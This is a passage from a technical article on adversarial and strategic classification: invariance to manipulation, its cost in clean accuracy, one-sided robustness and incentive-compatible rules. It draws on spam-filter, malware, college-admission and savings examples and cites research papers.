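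Each of these steps reduces the number of features the normaliser has left to remove, so the process must end. A program whose only such features are three "for" loops and two old-style printing commands needs five steps. Wang and colleagues report that normalising added less than 12 hours of computing, whereas the usual defence, training the classifier on simulated attacks (adversarial training), took more than 20 days.

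An exact method would identify the whole component and always pick the same member of it, but components can be enormous. A program with ten function calls, each with three interchangeable versions, has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 variants from substitution alone. Wang and colleagues therefore use a heuristic that applies simplifying steps until none remains. This process always ends, but it may leave two versions of the same program in different forms.

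Their results suggest that the heuristic isn't exact. With normalised programs, a neural network identified the right author for 78.7% of unaltered programs and 71.2% after an attack that used only the kinds of change the normaliser covers. A fully invariant classifier would have scored the same on both.

### Reversible actions, orbits and maximal invariants

Mathematicians have studied invariance mainly for reversible actions. Such actions form a group if they include doing nothing, the reverse of each action, and the combined effect of any two actions. For example, the reorderings of the words in a message form a group, as do multiplications by a positive number.

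When the actions form a group, the orbit of an input is the set of all inputs that the actions can turn it into. These orbits are the connected components. Every action has an inverse, so if an arrow leads from x to y, another leads from y to x. Any backward arrow in a chain can therefore be replaced by a forward one, and the group contains a single action with the same effect as the whole chain.

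A maximal invariant is a function M that is constant on each orbit and takes different values on different orbits. For reordering, the list of how many times each word appears is a maximal invariant. The total number of words is invariant but not maximal, because "cheap watches" and "good morning" each have two words and no reordering turns one into the other.

If M is a maximal invariant, every invariant classifier f has the form f(x) = k(M(x)) for some rule k. To see this, let k(m) be f's output on the orbit where M equals m. This output is unique because M equals m on only one orbit and f is constant there. Conversely, any rule applied to M is invariant because M is. A maximal invariant therefore contains all the information that an invariant classifier can use. A canonical form is a maximal invariant because each orbit has its own representative.

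Equivalently, the inputs that an invariant function maps to a given output always form one or more whole orbits, as Ngairangbam and Spannowsky (2024) explain in *Optimal Symmetries in Binary Classification*. If there is only one orbit, the action is called transitive (*Non-parametric Hypothesis Tests for Distributional Group Symmetry*, 2023), and every invariant function is constant.

Whether actions are reversible doesn't determine the number of components. In the two-feature spam filter, the spammer can remove the flagged word but not put it back, and there are two components. If senders can add and delete any word, every action is reversible, but all messages form a single component.

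Irreversible actions are troublesome because they destroy information. Soatto (2008), in *Steps Toward a Theory of Visual Information*, separates the unwanted variation in photographs into reversible changes, such as a change of contrast, and irreversible ones, such as occlusion, in which one object hides part of another. Changing the contrast of a picture alters its brightness values but not the direction in which brightness increases at each point, so a classifier can use those directions. Soatto argues that if all the unwanted variation were reversible, a classifier could ignore it without losing anything that matters to the decision. (Soatto has in mind variation that is irrelevant to the right answer, unlike a spammer's choice of words.)

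Occlusion has no such remedy in general, because photographs of two different signs may be identical once something covers the parts that differ. Soatto suggests collecting more data, since a camera can move around an obstacle or closer to a blurred object. This would help a car when a parked van blocks its view of a sign, but not when a sticker covers part of the sign, because the sticker hides the same part from every angle.

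If an adversary can change x into z and reverse the change, giving both inputs the same output never reduces accuracy under attack. When the outputs differ, an adversary who can reach either input can reach both and choose between their outputs, at least one of which is wrong. Wang and colleagues prove this for whole sets of inputs that can all be changed into one another.

When actions are one-way, though, invariance can reduce accuracy under attack. Suppose x can become either z₁ or z₂, and neither of these can become anything else. Invariance then forces z₁ and z₂ to have the same output. A classifier that gives them different outputs will fail on x, but may still get more answers right under attack if z₁ and z₂ are much more common than x.

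For this reason, Wang and colleagues later stopped converting whole components to a canonical form. They convert only inputs that an attacker can turn into one another, and use adversarial training against the remaining actions. Their malware detector treats each of nearly 2,000 groups of interchangeable function calls as a single feature, so it is invariant to replacing a call with an equivalent one. It has only adversarial training against attackers who add calls, and no such guarantee.

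### Programs that behave alike

Malware authors can rewrite a program in any way that preserves its behaviour, so a natural action set contains every such rewrite. Each component is then the set of all programs with a given behaviour. There are infinitely many components, so by the theorem there are infinitely many invariant classifiers, but algorithms can compute only the constant ones.

To prove this, suppose that a detector D always gives an answer, is invariant to every behaviour-preserving rewrite and isn't constant. Let E be a program that runs forever and does nothing, and suppose D labels E harmless. Since D isn't constant, it labels some program M malicious. Take any program P, and build a program Q that first runs P, hiding anything P does, and then behaves like M.

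If P eventually stops, Q behaves like M, so D must label Q malicious. If P never stops, Q behaves like E, so D must label Q harmless. D's answer would therefore reveal whether P ever stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program. If D labels E malicious instead, the same argument works with the labels exchanged. This result is a case of Rice's theorem, which covers every non-trivial property of a program's behaviour.

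So no algorithm can compute an exact canonical form for these components either, because comparing the canonical forms of two programs would show whether they behave alike. The proof relies on programs that may run forever. If every program finished within a fixed time and its inputs had a maximum size, an algorithm could in principle compare two programs by running both on every input, but there are usually far too many inputs to try.

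*Arms Race in Adversarial Malware Detection* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021), a survey, lists among the field's standard assumptions an "oracle" that can determine whether two files have the same functionality. In practice, the oracle's place is taken by human analysts or by automated tools that run each file in an isolated environment and monitor what it does. Such tests can miss behaviour that appears only under unusual conditions.

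Designers can still guarantee invariance for a limited list of rewrites without knowing the components exactly. Any conversion N that satisfies N(a(x)) = N(x) for every action a on the list is safe, even if it also gives some inputs from different components the same form. If a designer can't establish whether two function calls are always interchangeable, treating them as the same call keeps the guarantee and at worst reduces accuracy. Treating them as different voids the guarantee if an attacker can exchange them.

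The loss of accuracy can be noticeable. Ngairangbam and Spannowsky classified jets, the sprays of particles produced by collisions at the Large Hadron Collider. They found that a classifier whose output is unchanged by any reordering of a jet's particles can do worse than one that is invariant to fewer reorderings, because the larger group of reorderings discards information about which particles are of which kind. If the list of rewrites includes every rewrite that preserves a program's behaviour, then by the proof above, the only computable grouping coarse enough to be safe puts all programs together.

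### Errors in the assumed action set

A single overlooked action can join two components. In the two-feature spam filter, hijacking an old account adds an arrow from "new, absent" to "old, absent". All four points then form one component, and only the two constant filters are still invariant.

An overlooked arrow from x to z is useful to every adversary who can reach x. If the known actions are reversible, the mistake exposes x's whole component. Otherwise, it exposes only x and the inputs from which arrows lead to x.

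Wang and colleagues measured the effect in an experiment on program authorship. The attack uses 42 kinds of rewriting, and their normaliser covers 35. They deliberately left out the other seven, which include renaming variables to imitate another programmer, because names are strong evidence of who wrote a program. When the attacker could use all 42, the network's accuracy fell from 71.2% to 49.9%. The accuracy of a random forest, which combines many decision trees, fell from 70.5% to 37.3%. Without normalisation, both kinds of classifier scored about 1% against the same attack. The incomplete normaliser therefore still helped considerably, but it no longer supported any guarantee.

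Li and colleagues conclude from their survey that an effective defence often requires knowing the attacker's action set, and they consider this one reason good defences are hard to design. Wang and colleagues assume the designer knows this set, since nobody can formally evaluate a defence against unknown actions.

A designer who doesn't know the action set may be able to estimate it from how people respond to a decision rule. Lechner, Urner and Ben-David (2023), in *Strategic Classification with Unknown User Manipulations*, consider a university that has records of past students and publishes new admission criteria each year. Some applicants then alter their applications to meet the criteria, and the university sees that year's applications long before it learns who will graduate.

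The simplest case is a pass mark, where every applicant can raise their score by up to the same unknown amount. Suppose that in the original records, 40% of applicants score 60 or more and another 10% score between 55 and 60. The university announces a pass mark of 60, and the next year 50% of applicants reach it. If the two years' applicants are otherwise similar, they can evidently raise their scores by about five points. The university can then adjust the pass mark and repeat the comparison.

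Lechner and colleagues prove that in this case, a learner can get arbitrarily close to the best possible pass mark. The number of applications needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the permitted excess error, while the number of rounds grows only with its logarithm. They extend the method to more complicated rules, provided the true manipulation graph belongs to a known family, such as graphs that differ only in how far people can move.

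Their aim is to discourage applicants from gaming the criteria, which is a weaker requirement than invariance. Their data are also less informative about invariance because, in their model, people alter an application only to turn a rejection into an acceptance. The applications therefore contain no changes that would turn an acceptance into a rejection or leave the decision unchanged.

An invariant rule gives nobody a reason to alter anything, so it produces no evidence about the action set. If the designer has overlooked a profitable action, altered applications will eventually reveal it, but only after somebody has used it. An attacker who needs to succeed only once can save an action the designer doesn't know about for that one attempt.

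## What invariance costs in clean accuracy

An invariant classifier gives the same output to every input in a connected component of the manipulation graph, so the designer chooses one label per component. The most accurate choice is the label that is correct most often in that component.

### The majority rule

Let p(x, y) be the probability that a random unaltered input is x and its correct label is y. A classifier f then has clean accuracy Σ p(x, f(x)), summed over all inputs. If f is invariant, it outputs a single label ℓ throughout a component C. The inputs in C contribute p(C, ℓ) to the accuracy, where p(C, ℓ) is the sum of p(x, ℓ) over every x in C. The choice for one component doesn't affect any other, so the designer does best by giving each component its majority label, the one with the largest p(C, ℓ). With two labels, such as spam and legitimate, the errors are the inputs with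 the less common label in each component:

lowest error with invariance = Σ over components C of min[p(C, spam), p(C, legitimate)]

Without the restriction, the designer can choose a label for each input separately:

lowest error without it = Σ over inputs x of min[p(x, spam), p(x, legitimate)]

The accuracy lost to invariance is the difference between these two sums. It is never negative, because a classifier that can label each input separately can also give a whole component the same label. With two labels, it never exceeds 50 percentage points, because always predicting the more common label is invariant and right at least half the time.

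*A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) proves the majority rule for reversible actions and any number of labels. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (2022) gives a simpler version, which counts the inputs in an orbit without weighting them by how common they are. The argument above doesn't need reversibility, because it assumes only that the output is constant on each component.

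Wang, Zhu and colleagues tested the formula on printed digits, with a network whose output doesn't change when an image is rotated by a quarter turn or mirrored. A 6 turned upside down is a 9, so the network should misclassify half of the sixes and nines, or 10% of all images. Its actual error was 7.5%, compared with 3.4% for an ordinary network. They suspect that in some fonts an upside-down 9 differs slightly from a 6. If so, some sixes and nines lie in separate components, and the calculation assumed too few components.

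### The cost for the two-feature spam filter

In the spam table, the two components are the new accounts, which sent 360 spam messages and 100 legitimate ones, and the old accounts, which sent 90 and 450. The best invariant filter therefore flags all messages from new accounts and passes all messages from old ones, making 100 + 90 = 190 errors in 1,000 messages. Without the invariance requirement, the best filter misclassifies only the smaller count in each row, making 20 + 60 + 40 + 20 = 140 errors. Invariance adds 50 errors, which lowers accuracy by 5 percentage points.

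| Rule | Clean accuracy | Accuracy when every spammer drops the word |
|---|---|---|
| Flag messages with the word | 86.0% | 49.0% |
| Flag new accounts | 81.0% | 81.0% |
| Flag nothing | 55.0% | 55.0% |

The two filters treat messages differently in only two rows of the original table, and the invariant filter is less accurate in both. Among messages from new accounts without the word, it catches 60 spam messages but blocks 80 legitimate ones, so it classifies 20 fewer messages correctly. Among messages from old accounts with the word, it delivers 40 legitimate messages but lets 70 spam messages through, so it classifies 30 fewer correctly.

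Now suppose spammers remove the word from only a share r of the spam containing it. The filter that looks for the word classifies 860 − 370r messages correctly, and the invariant filter classifies 810 correctly. The invariant filter is better once r exceeds 50/370, or about 13.5%.

Account age is valuable here, but clean data don't show it. The most accurate filter ignores age, so adding it to a filter that already uses the word doesn't improve clean accuracy. *Pre-Selection of Independent Binary Features* (2012), a paper on diagnosing the sheep disease scrapie, explains why. An extra yes/no feature reduces the lowest possible error only if it changes the better label for some inputs, so nobody can judge a feature's worth in isolation. A designer who discards features that don't improve clean accuracy would discard account age, leaving only the word. The best invariant filter would then be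 right 55% of the time instead of 81%.

If spammers learn to hijack old accounts, only the constant filters remain invariant. The better of them scores 55.0%, so the loss in accuracy rises from 5 points to 31. Invariance may not be worth that loss. If a share h of the spam from new accounts moves to hijacked ones, the filter that flags new accounts classifies 810 − 360h messages correctly, so it beats the constant filter until h exceeds 260/360, or about 72%. If hijacking is expensive and therefore rare, a designer who insists on invariance to it gains very little by giving up a useful filter.

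### When the cost is zero

Within a component whose majority label is ℓ, each input x adds to the cost the difference between p(x, y) for its own best label y and p(x, ℓ). None of these differences is negative, so they add up to zero only if every one of them is zero. Invariance is therefore free exactly when each component has a label that is a best choice for every input in it. (Inputs that never occur in unaltered data don't count, and with continuous inputs the condition may fail on a set of probability zero.)

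*On The Classification-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff* (2019) proves the corresponding result for any processing of an input before classification, including conversion to a canonical form. Processing never reduces the lowest possible error, and it leaves that error unchanged exactly when it never gives the same result for two inputs that have opposite best labels, each strictly better than the alternative.

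This condition can hold even when the classifier loses a great deal of information. Suppose a component contains two equally common inputs, with spam probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. The best label for both is spam, so a classifier that can tell them apart has an average error of (0.1 + 0.4)/2 = 0.25. A classifier that can't tell them apart can use only their average spam probability, 0.75, but it also labels both as spam and has the same error. If the probabilities were 0.9 and 0.4, the best labels would differ. The first classifier would still have an error of 0.25, but the second would have an error of 0.35.

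*On Convergence of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers over Feature Transformations* (2020) considers replacing each input with its best label. This leaves only as many distinct inputs as there are labels, but doesn't reduce accuracy. Measures of lost information can therefore overstate the loss of accuracy. *Feature Selection via Mutual Information* (2019) proves that removing a set of features raises the lowest possible error by at most √(2ν), where ν is an information score for those features. Because this is only an upper bound, the error may rise little even when ν is large.

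The lost information does matter if the filter outputs a probability instead of a label. In the example with 0.9 and 0.6, the best single score is the average, 0.75, which is off by 0.15 for each input. The mean squared error rises by 0.15² = 0.0225, the variance of the spam probability within the component. Wang, Zhu and colleagues prove the general result, and *On Uncertainty Calibration for Equivariant Functions* (2025) extends their bounds to calibration, how closely a classifier's stated confidence matches its accuracy.

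All these results concern the best possible classifier, which training may not find. Wang, Zhu and colleagues describe four points in space whose labels depend only on whether the point is above or below a horizontal plane. A classifier that must ignore which side a point is on can still label all four correctly from their other two coordinates, so the best such classifier loses no accuracy. But no straight line in those two coordinates separates the labels, so a linear classifier restricted to them gets at most three of the four right.

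A simulated robot had a similar difficulty in one of their experiments. It had to push a red cube to the left and a yellow triangle to the right, and shades of grey distinguished the two sides of the workspace. An ordinary network succeeded in 99.5% of tests. A network that had to mirror its action whenever the scene was mirrored succeeded in only 71.5%, although it could in principle have used the shades to tell the sides apart.

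### Symmetric data

Invariance is free whenever the probability of each label is the same throughout each component. *Probabilistic symmetries and invariant neural networks* studies reversible actions that change neither how common an input is nor its label probabilities. In that case, the label Y of an input X has the form

Y = f(η, M(X)),

where M is a maximal invariant and η is random noise unrelated to X. Anyone who knows M(X) gains nothing by seeing X as well. For example, if the order of a message's words is unrelated to whether it is spam once we know how often each word occurs, a filter can use the word counts alone.

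Dubois, Ullrich and colleagues (2021) show in *Lossy Compression for Lossless Prediction* how much data invariance can make redundant. Recording 1,000 tosses of a fair coin takes 1,000 bits. If the order doesn't matter, it is enough to record the number of heads, which takes about 6 bits on average. Dubois and colleagues built an image compressor on the same principle. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, its files were more than 1,000 times smaller than JPEG files, and classifiers that used them were no less accurate.

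The designer has to choose the right symmetry, though. Ngairangbam and Spannowsky trained networks to tell whether 30 noisy points came from the surface of a sphere or an upright cylinder. Any rotation leaves the sphere's distribution of points unchanged, but only reflections and rotations about its own axis leave the cylinder's unchanged. The researchers set each network to accept 95% of one shape and measured how much of the other it rejected. A network invariant to rotations about the vertical axis rejected practically all of it. A network invariant to all rotations rejected 90.5%, and one also invariant to shifts in position rejected 86.8%.

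An adversary's actions seldom match a symmetry of the data this closely. Among messages from new accounts in the spam table, 94% of those with the word are spam, compared with 43% of those without it. An accurate filter uses the word because of this difference, so spammers remove it. If invariance did not reduce accuracy, some filter with the highest possible accuracy would be invariant, and spammers could not change its output. Whenever invariance does reduce accuracy, every filter with the highest possible accuracy changes its output in response to some action.

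### Randomised classifiers

If an invariant classifier randomises, outputting label y with probability q(y) throughout component C, its accuracy there is Σ q(y) p(C, y). This is a weighted average of the accuracies from always outputting a single label, so it can't exceed the largest of them, which the majority rule achieves.

Since 78% of the 460 messages from new accounts are spam, a filter that always flags such messages is right on 360 of them. A filter that flags them at random 78% of the time, to match the frequency in the data, is right on only about 303 on average.

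*Learning Minimax Estimators via Online Learning* (2020) applies the same reasoning to statistical estimation. Randomising does not improve on the best deterministic method when the distribution is fixed, but the best method may have to be random when an opponent chooses the worst case. Even under attack, an invariant classifier is in the same position as a method facing a fixed distribution, because no adversarial action changes its output.

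If a classifier doesn't have to be invariant, randomising can make it more accurate under attack. Suppose that stop, yield and speed-limit signs are equally common, and that for each pair of these signs a vandal has a sticker that makes the two look identical. A deterministic classifier that recognises stop signs despite every sticker has to output "stop" whenever a sign could be a stop sign. The vandal can then make it wrong about every yield sign and every speed-limit sign, so it classifies at most a third of signs correctly under attack. No invariant classifier can do better. A classifier that tosses a coin between the two possible signs is right half the time, provided that the vandal can't predict the coin. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) analyses a game between attacker and defender in which a randomised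 classifier can outperform any deterministic one.

A practical disadvantage of randomising is that the same input can get different labels at different times. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) considers this undesirable for critical decisions and proposes drawing several sets of random numbers in advance, then taking a majority vote among the resulting classifiers.

### The trade-off between accuracy and sensitivity

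A classifier is either invariant or not, but a designer may want to make it only somewhat less sensitive to manipulation. Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2019), in *A Fundamental Performance Limitation for Adversarial Classification*, study how much clean accuracy this sacrifices in a simple setting. Each input is a single number from one of two classes, and the designer knows how the numbers in each class are distributed. A classifier is a set of boundaries that divide the number line between the two labels.

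They assume that an adversary who manipulates the data changes the parameters θ of the distributions, such as the average and spread of each class. The sensitivity of a classifier with accuracy A is

S = max over parameters θⱼ of |∂A/∂θⱼ|,

the rate at which accuracy changes with the parameter that affects it most. Sensitivity therefore measures changes in accuracy, whereas invariance concerns changes in output.

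They prove that the most accurate classifier is never the least sensitive, because a small shift in its boundaries reduces its sensitivity. The shift normally also reduces accuracy, which was already at its maximum. The proof requires smooth distributions and one parameter that affects accuracy more than any other. At least one boundary must also lie where the two classes' probability curves properly cross, and its best position must depend on that parameter.

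The first reductions in sensitivity lower accuracy only slightly. The accuracy curve is flat near a maximum, so a small shift δ lowers accuracy by an amount proportional to δ² but lowers sensitivity by an amount proportional to δ. In a numerical example, the two classes are equally common and normally distributed, one with mean 0 and standard deviation 9, the other with mean 9 and standard deviation 4. The example compares two classifiers, each of which assigns the numbers between its boundaries to the narrower class.

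| Boundaries | Sensitivity | Clean accuracy | Accuracy after the narrower class spreads out | Accuracy after both classes shift and spread out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.65 and 18.78 | 0.0334 | 78.9% | 68.6% | 68.1% |
| 1.83 and 20.60 | 0.0201 | 77.7% | 69.5% | 69.4% |

Giving up 1.25 points of clean accuracy gained 0.9 points in one attack and 1.3 in the other.

Al Makdah and colleagues also computed the lowest sensitivity possible at each level of accuracy. For a given number of boundaries, this curve depends only on the two distributions, so no training method can get below it. A constant classifier lies at one end of the curve, with a sensitivity of zero and an accuracy of 50%. If an adversary can change the input freely, only constant classifiers are invariant.

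Better data can improve both quantities at once. When the two classes are further apart, the most accurate classifier is both more accurate and less sensitive. The trade-off can also disappear. With averages of 0 and 5 and standard deviations of 4 and 3, two parameters tie for the largest effect, and the most accurate classifier can't be made less sensitive by a small shift. (The trade-off returns if sensitivity combines the effects of all the parameters.)

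Their abstract says that greater sensitivity is inevitable for classifiers that maximise accuracy, and they conjecture that the result extends to more general problems. The abstract's claim is too strong in general, because if an input has other features and the zero-cost condition holds, at least one classifier with maximum accuracy is invariant.

### Unequal error costs

Accuracy counts every error equally, but most people would rather delete a spam message themselves than lose a legitimate one. A useless classifier can also have high accuracy. Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, point out that if one class is 999 times as common as the other, a classifier that always predicts the common class is 99.9% accurate. Requiring invariance then lowers accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, even if the only invariant classifiers never detect the rare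 class.

Suppose blocking a legitimate message is k times as bad as delivering a spam message. A filter should then flag an input with spam probability p if (1 − p)k < p, that is, if p > k/(k + 1). The majority rule changes in the same way, so an invariant filter should flag a component if its spam count exceeds k times its legitimate count. The next table gives the lowest total loss for the 1,000 messages, counting each delivered spam message as 1.

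| k | Best unrestricted filter | Best invariant filter | Cost of invariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 140 | 190 | 50 |
| 2 | 190 | 290 | 100 |
| 5 | 250 | 450 | 200 |
| 15 | 450 | 450 | 0 |

At k = 5, the unrestricted filter still flags messages from new accounts that contain the word, since 94% of them are spam. The invariant filter has to treat all new accounts alike. Only 78% of their messages are spam, which is too low to justify flagging them, so it passes everything. At k = 15, flagging is no longer worthwhile for the unrestricted filter either. Both filters then pass all messages, including spam, so the invariant filter does no worse.

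Invariance can also reduce clean accuracy at one value of k but not at another. The two inputs with spam probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 need the same label when k = 1 but different labels when k = 4, because the threshold is then 0.8. If all inputs within each component have the same label probabilities, invariance doesn't reduce clean accuracy for any k.

### Uncertainty about how often attacks occur

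The break-even share of 13.5% comes from comparing the invariant filter with one whose designer ignored attacks. A designer who expects some attacks can build a filter that outperforms both. Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial classification*, propose a filter that accounts for every original message a spammer could have turned into the one received, weighting each by how common it is and by the estimated probability that the spammer would have made that change.

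In the two-feature example, suppose spammers on new and old accounts alike remove the word from a share r of the messages that contain it. New accounts then send 60 + 300r spam messages and 80 legitimate ones without the word, so the filter should start flagging these messages once r exceeds 1/15. Old accounts send 70(1 − r) spam messages and 40 legitimate ones with the word, so the filter should stop flagging those once r exceeds 3/7.

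| Rule | Correct out of 1,000 | Best when r is |
|---|---|---|
| Flag messages with the word | 860 − 370r | below 6.7% |
| Flag new accounts and messages with the word | 840 − 70r | between 6.7% and 42.9% |
| Flag new accounts | 810 | above 42.9% |

For any fixed rule, the number of correct answers changes linearly with r, so a designer who is unsure of r needs only its expected value to choose between the rules.

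Naveiro and colleagues tested their method on 4,601 emails, with simulated spammers who could add one innocent word to each message. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), this attack reduced the accuracy of a naive Bayes filter from 88.6% to 76.1% and raised the share of spam it missed from 19% to 50%. The new method stayed above 90% accuracy on the altered messages, better than naive Bayes on unaltered ones. Its accuracy still exceeded 87% when the spammers' behavior differed from the method's assumptions. However, the spammers could make only one small change to each message, and the filter was built with information about what kind of change it would be.

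The share r is also hard to estimate in advance, because it depends on the filter. Spammers remove the word only if the filter penalises it, so a low share measured under an old filter doesn't predict what they will do under a new one. In the worst case, r = 1, the three rules score 49%, 77% and 81%, so a designer preparing for that case would choose the invariant filter, which scores highest.

Defending against the worst-case attack doesn't always lead to invariance, though. Roussillon and Loiseau (2021), in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, model an attacker who can submit any input, so an invariant detector would have to treat every input the same. The defender knows how often attacks occur and the loss from each false alarm, but not which of several kinds of attacker is responsible. The best defence maximises the defender's average payoff against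 the most damaging attacks, and it flags different inputs with different probabilities.

A classifier can remove the incentive to manipulate it without giving every input the same output, because attackers value some inputs more than others. Suppose a card thief keeps the value of any purchase the bank doesn't flag. If the bank flags a $200 purchase with probability 75% and never flags a $50 one, the thief expects $50 from either. The thief can change the bank's response by buying something cheaper, but gains nothing from it. The bank also inconveniences far fewer honest customers than it would by flagging every purchase.

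## Adversaries who want only one outcome

A spammer wants messages delivered and has no use for a change that gets one blocked. Strong non-manipulability rules out both kinds of change, so a designer who faces only spammers can ask for less. A classifier has one-sided robustness if no manipulative action gains the adversary a more favourable output. With two outputs, let f(x) = 1 be the one the adversary wants and f(x) = 0 the other. The condition is then

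f(x′) ≤ f(x) whenever an arrow leads from x to x′.

Every invariant classifier meets this condition, so the most accurate one-sided robust classifier is at least as accurate on clean data as the most accurate invariant one. The condition also holds for sequences of actions, because each action can only leave the output the same or make it worse for the adversary. If the adversary can undo an action, the inequality holds in both directions, so the outputs before and after it must be equal. One-sided robustness can therefore allow higher clean accuracy than invariance only when the adversary can't undo some of its actions.

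In the two-feature spam filter, the most accurate rule marks a message as spam exactly when it contains the flagged word, and is right on 86% of messages. Suppose spammers can add the word but not remove it. Adding it only gets their messages blocked, so this rule is already one-sidedly robust, with no loss of accuracy. An invariant rule would still have to ignore the word, and would be right on only 81% of messages.

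Now suppose spammers can remove the word but not add it. A one-sidedly robust filter can't pass messages without the word while flagging similar ones that contain it. That leaves three options for each age of account, with these numbers of correct answers:

| Sender's account | Flag all messages | Pass all messages | Pass only messages with the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 360 | 100 | 80 |
| Old | 90 | 450 | 60 |

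The best choices give 360 + 450 = 810 correct answers out of 1,000, the same 81% as the best invariant filter. One-sided robustness allows nine filters here, compared with four under invariance, but the five extra filters all reward senders for including a suspicious word.

When spammers can only add the word, a rival can still exploit the 86% rule by adding the word to a company's newsletter to get the newsletter blocked. To stop both adversaries, the designer needs f(x′) ≤ f(x) and f(x′) ≥ f(x) along the same arrow, which together require invariance. Protecting against both lowers accuracy by five points.

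### When one-sided robustness loses nothing

Zhang and Conitzer call one-sidedly robust classifiers incentive-compatible, and ask how they compare with rules that people do have a reason to manipulate. In their model, a designer learns a rule from unaltered records and then publishes it. Everyone wants to be accepted. A person with features x can report x itself or any x′ to which an arrow leads from x, and reports one that the rule accepts if there is one. The rule's decisions in practice are therefore those of an effective classifier,

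f̂(x) = the largest f(x′) among all the x′ that a person at x can report.

In the savings example, customers can show any balance up to their own. Suppose a charity wants to exclude the rich, so it accepts only balances between $1,000 and $2,000. A customer with $50,000 can show $1,500 and get in, so the charity refuses only people with less than $1,000. Any other rule also becomes a minimum balance, set by the lowest balance it accepts. A bank that lends against savings loses nothing from this, because it wants a minimum balance anyway.

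The charity could instead announce a minimum balance of $1,000 and make the same decisions without anyone having to move money around. Zhang and Conitzer prove that a designer can always replace a rule in this way exactly when manipulation is transitive, meaning that if x₁ can become x₂ and x₂ can become x₃, then x₁ can become x₃. When such a replacement is always possible, economists say that the revelation principle holds.

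To see why transitivity is enough, suppose x₁ can become x₂ and f̂ accepts x₂. Then x₂ can become some x₃ that f accepts. By transitivity, x₁ can become x₃, so f̂ also accepts x₁. The effective classifier f̂ is therefore one-sidedly robust, and the designer can publish it in place of f.

To see why transitivity is necessary, suppose that x₁ can become x₂ and x₂ can become x₃, but x₁ can't become x₃. Let f accept only x₃. Then f̂ accepts x₂ and refuses x₁. Since x₁ can become x₂, f̂ isn't one-sidedly robust, and publishing it would change the decisions.

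When manipulation is transitive, the best one-sidedly robust rule is as accurate as any rule can be once people respond to it. Another rule may be more accurate on unaltered inputs, but it loses that advantage once people respond. In the spam example, no fixed filter can classify more than 81% of messages correctly once spammers remove the word whenever this helps them.

One-sided robustness also reduces the amount of data a designer needs. Normally, a learner who considers every possible rule can't generalise, because the correct labels of some inputs don't restrict the labels of the others. One-sided robustness connects them: a rule that accepts a $1,000 balance must also accept a $5,000 one. Zhang and Conitzer show that, to get within ε of the accuracy of the best one-sidedly robust rule with probability 1 − δ, a designer needs a number of examples proportional to at most

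(d + log(1/δ)) / ε²,

where d is the size of the largest set of inputs none of which can be turned into another, by any number of actions.

The number d is the VC dimension of the one-sidedly robust rules, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that they can label in every possible way. For any members chosen from a set of mutually unreachable inputs, the rule that accepts exactly the inputs that can reach a chosen member is one-sidedly robust and refuses the rest of the set. But if some x in a set can reach another member x′, no one-sidedly robust rule can refuse x and accept x′. The largest set that the rules can label in every way is therefore the largest set of mutually unreachable inputs, which has d members.

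For savings, d = 1 because any balance can become any lower one, even though there are infinitely many possible balances. For the spam filter, d = 2. If inputs have 20 yes/no features and people can only remove features, d is at least 184,756, because there are that many inputs with exactly ten features and none of them can be turned into another. The bound is therefore most useful where manipulation links most inputs, which is also where one-sided robustness leaves the designer the least choice.

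### Withheld test scores

Applicants to American colleges can take either of two admission tests, the SAT and the ACT. Some take both and report only the better score. The college can't distinguish them from applicants who took one test for innocent reasons. Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data*, work through an example with eight equally common groups:

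| SAT | ACT | Share who should be admitted |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | 90% |
| High | Low | 70% |
| Low | High | 30% |
| Low | Low | 10% |
| High | Not taken | 60% |
| Not taken | High | 60% |
| Low | Not taken | 20% |
| Not taken | Low | 20% |

If nobody withheld a score, the college's best rule would be to admit the four groups in which most applicants deserve admission, and it would be right 75% of the time. But applicants with a low SAT score and a high ACT score would then hide the SAT score and get in, which lowers accuracy to 70%. The best one-sidedly robust rule rejects applicants who report only a high ACT score, and is right 72.5% of the time.

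That rule admits applicants who report only a high SAT score, because any of them who are hiding a low ACT score belong to a group the college wants to admit anyway. It rejects applicants who took only the ACT and did well, even though 60% of them deserve a place, because others can imitate them.

Invariance would reduce clean accuracy by 20 percentage points here, compared with 2.5 for one-sided robustness. Withholding a score links all eight groups into a single connected component, so an invariant rule must admit everyone or nobody, and refusing everyone is right 55% of the time.

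If every applicant had taken both tests, the college could refuse anyone with a missing score. Withholding is a problem only because some scores are missing for other reasons.

Krishnaswamy and colleagues find the best rule by treating the inputs as junctions in a network of pipes. A pipe runs from a source to each input, with a capacity equal to the share of people at that input whom the college should refuse. Another runs from each input to a drain, with a capacity equal to the share it should admit. If x can become x′, a pipe with unlimited capacity runs from x to x′.

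The task is to separate the source from the drain by cutting pipes with the smallest total capacity. The rule refuses inputs on the source's side and admits those on the drain's side. Each cut pipe represents the errors the rule makes at one input, and the unbreakable pipes prevent it from refusing x while admitting x′. Standard algorithms solve this problem in time polynomial in the number of inputs. With limited data, though, the resulting rule can be complicated and overfit the sample.

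Krishnaswamy and colleagues also give two simpler constructions. One is a collection of smaller rules, each of which rejects anyone who doesn't report all the features it requires. An applicant who satisfies any one of these rules is accepted. Withholding a feature can only disqualify the applicant from some of the rules. Every one-sidedly robust rule for this problem has this form. The other is a weighted sum in which all features and weights are positive, so leaving out a feature never raises the score. This is a monotone classifier, a type that malware researchers also use.

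In tests on real data sets, the collection of rules was the most reliable method when there were few features, and the weighted sum did best when there were many. Zhang and Conitzer say that, on credit-approval data, well-designed methods can do almost as well when applicants withhold information as when the data is unaltered.

### Rules that work because people manipulate

Transitivity can fail when time, money or effort limits the total change a person can make. Otherwise, a person who can make two changes can usually make one after the other. Zhang and Conitzer give an example with three inputs, in which x₁ can become x₂ and x₂ can become x₃, but x₁ can't become x₃. Half of all people start with features x₁ and deserve to be refused. The other half start with x₂ and deserve to be accepted, so nobody starts at x₃.

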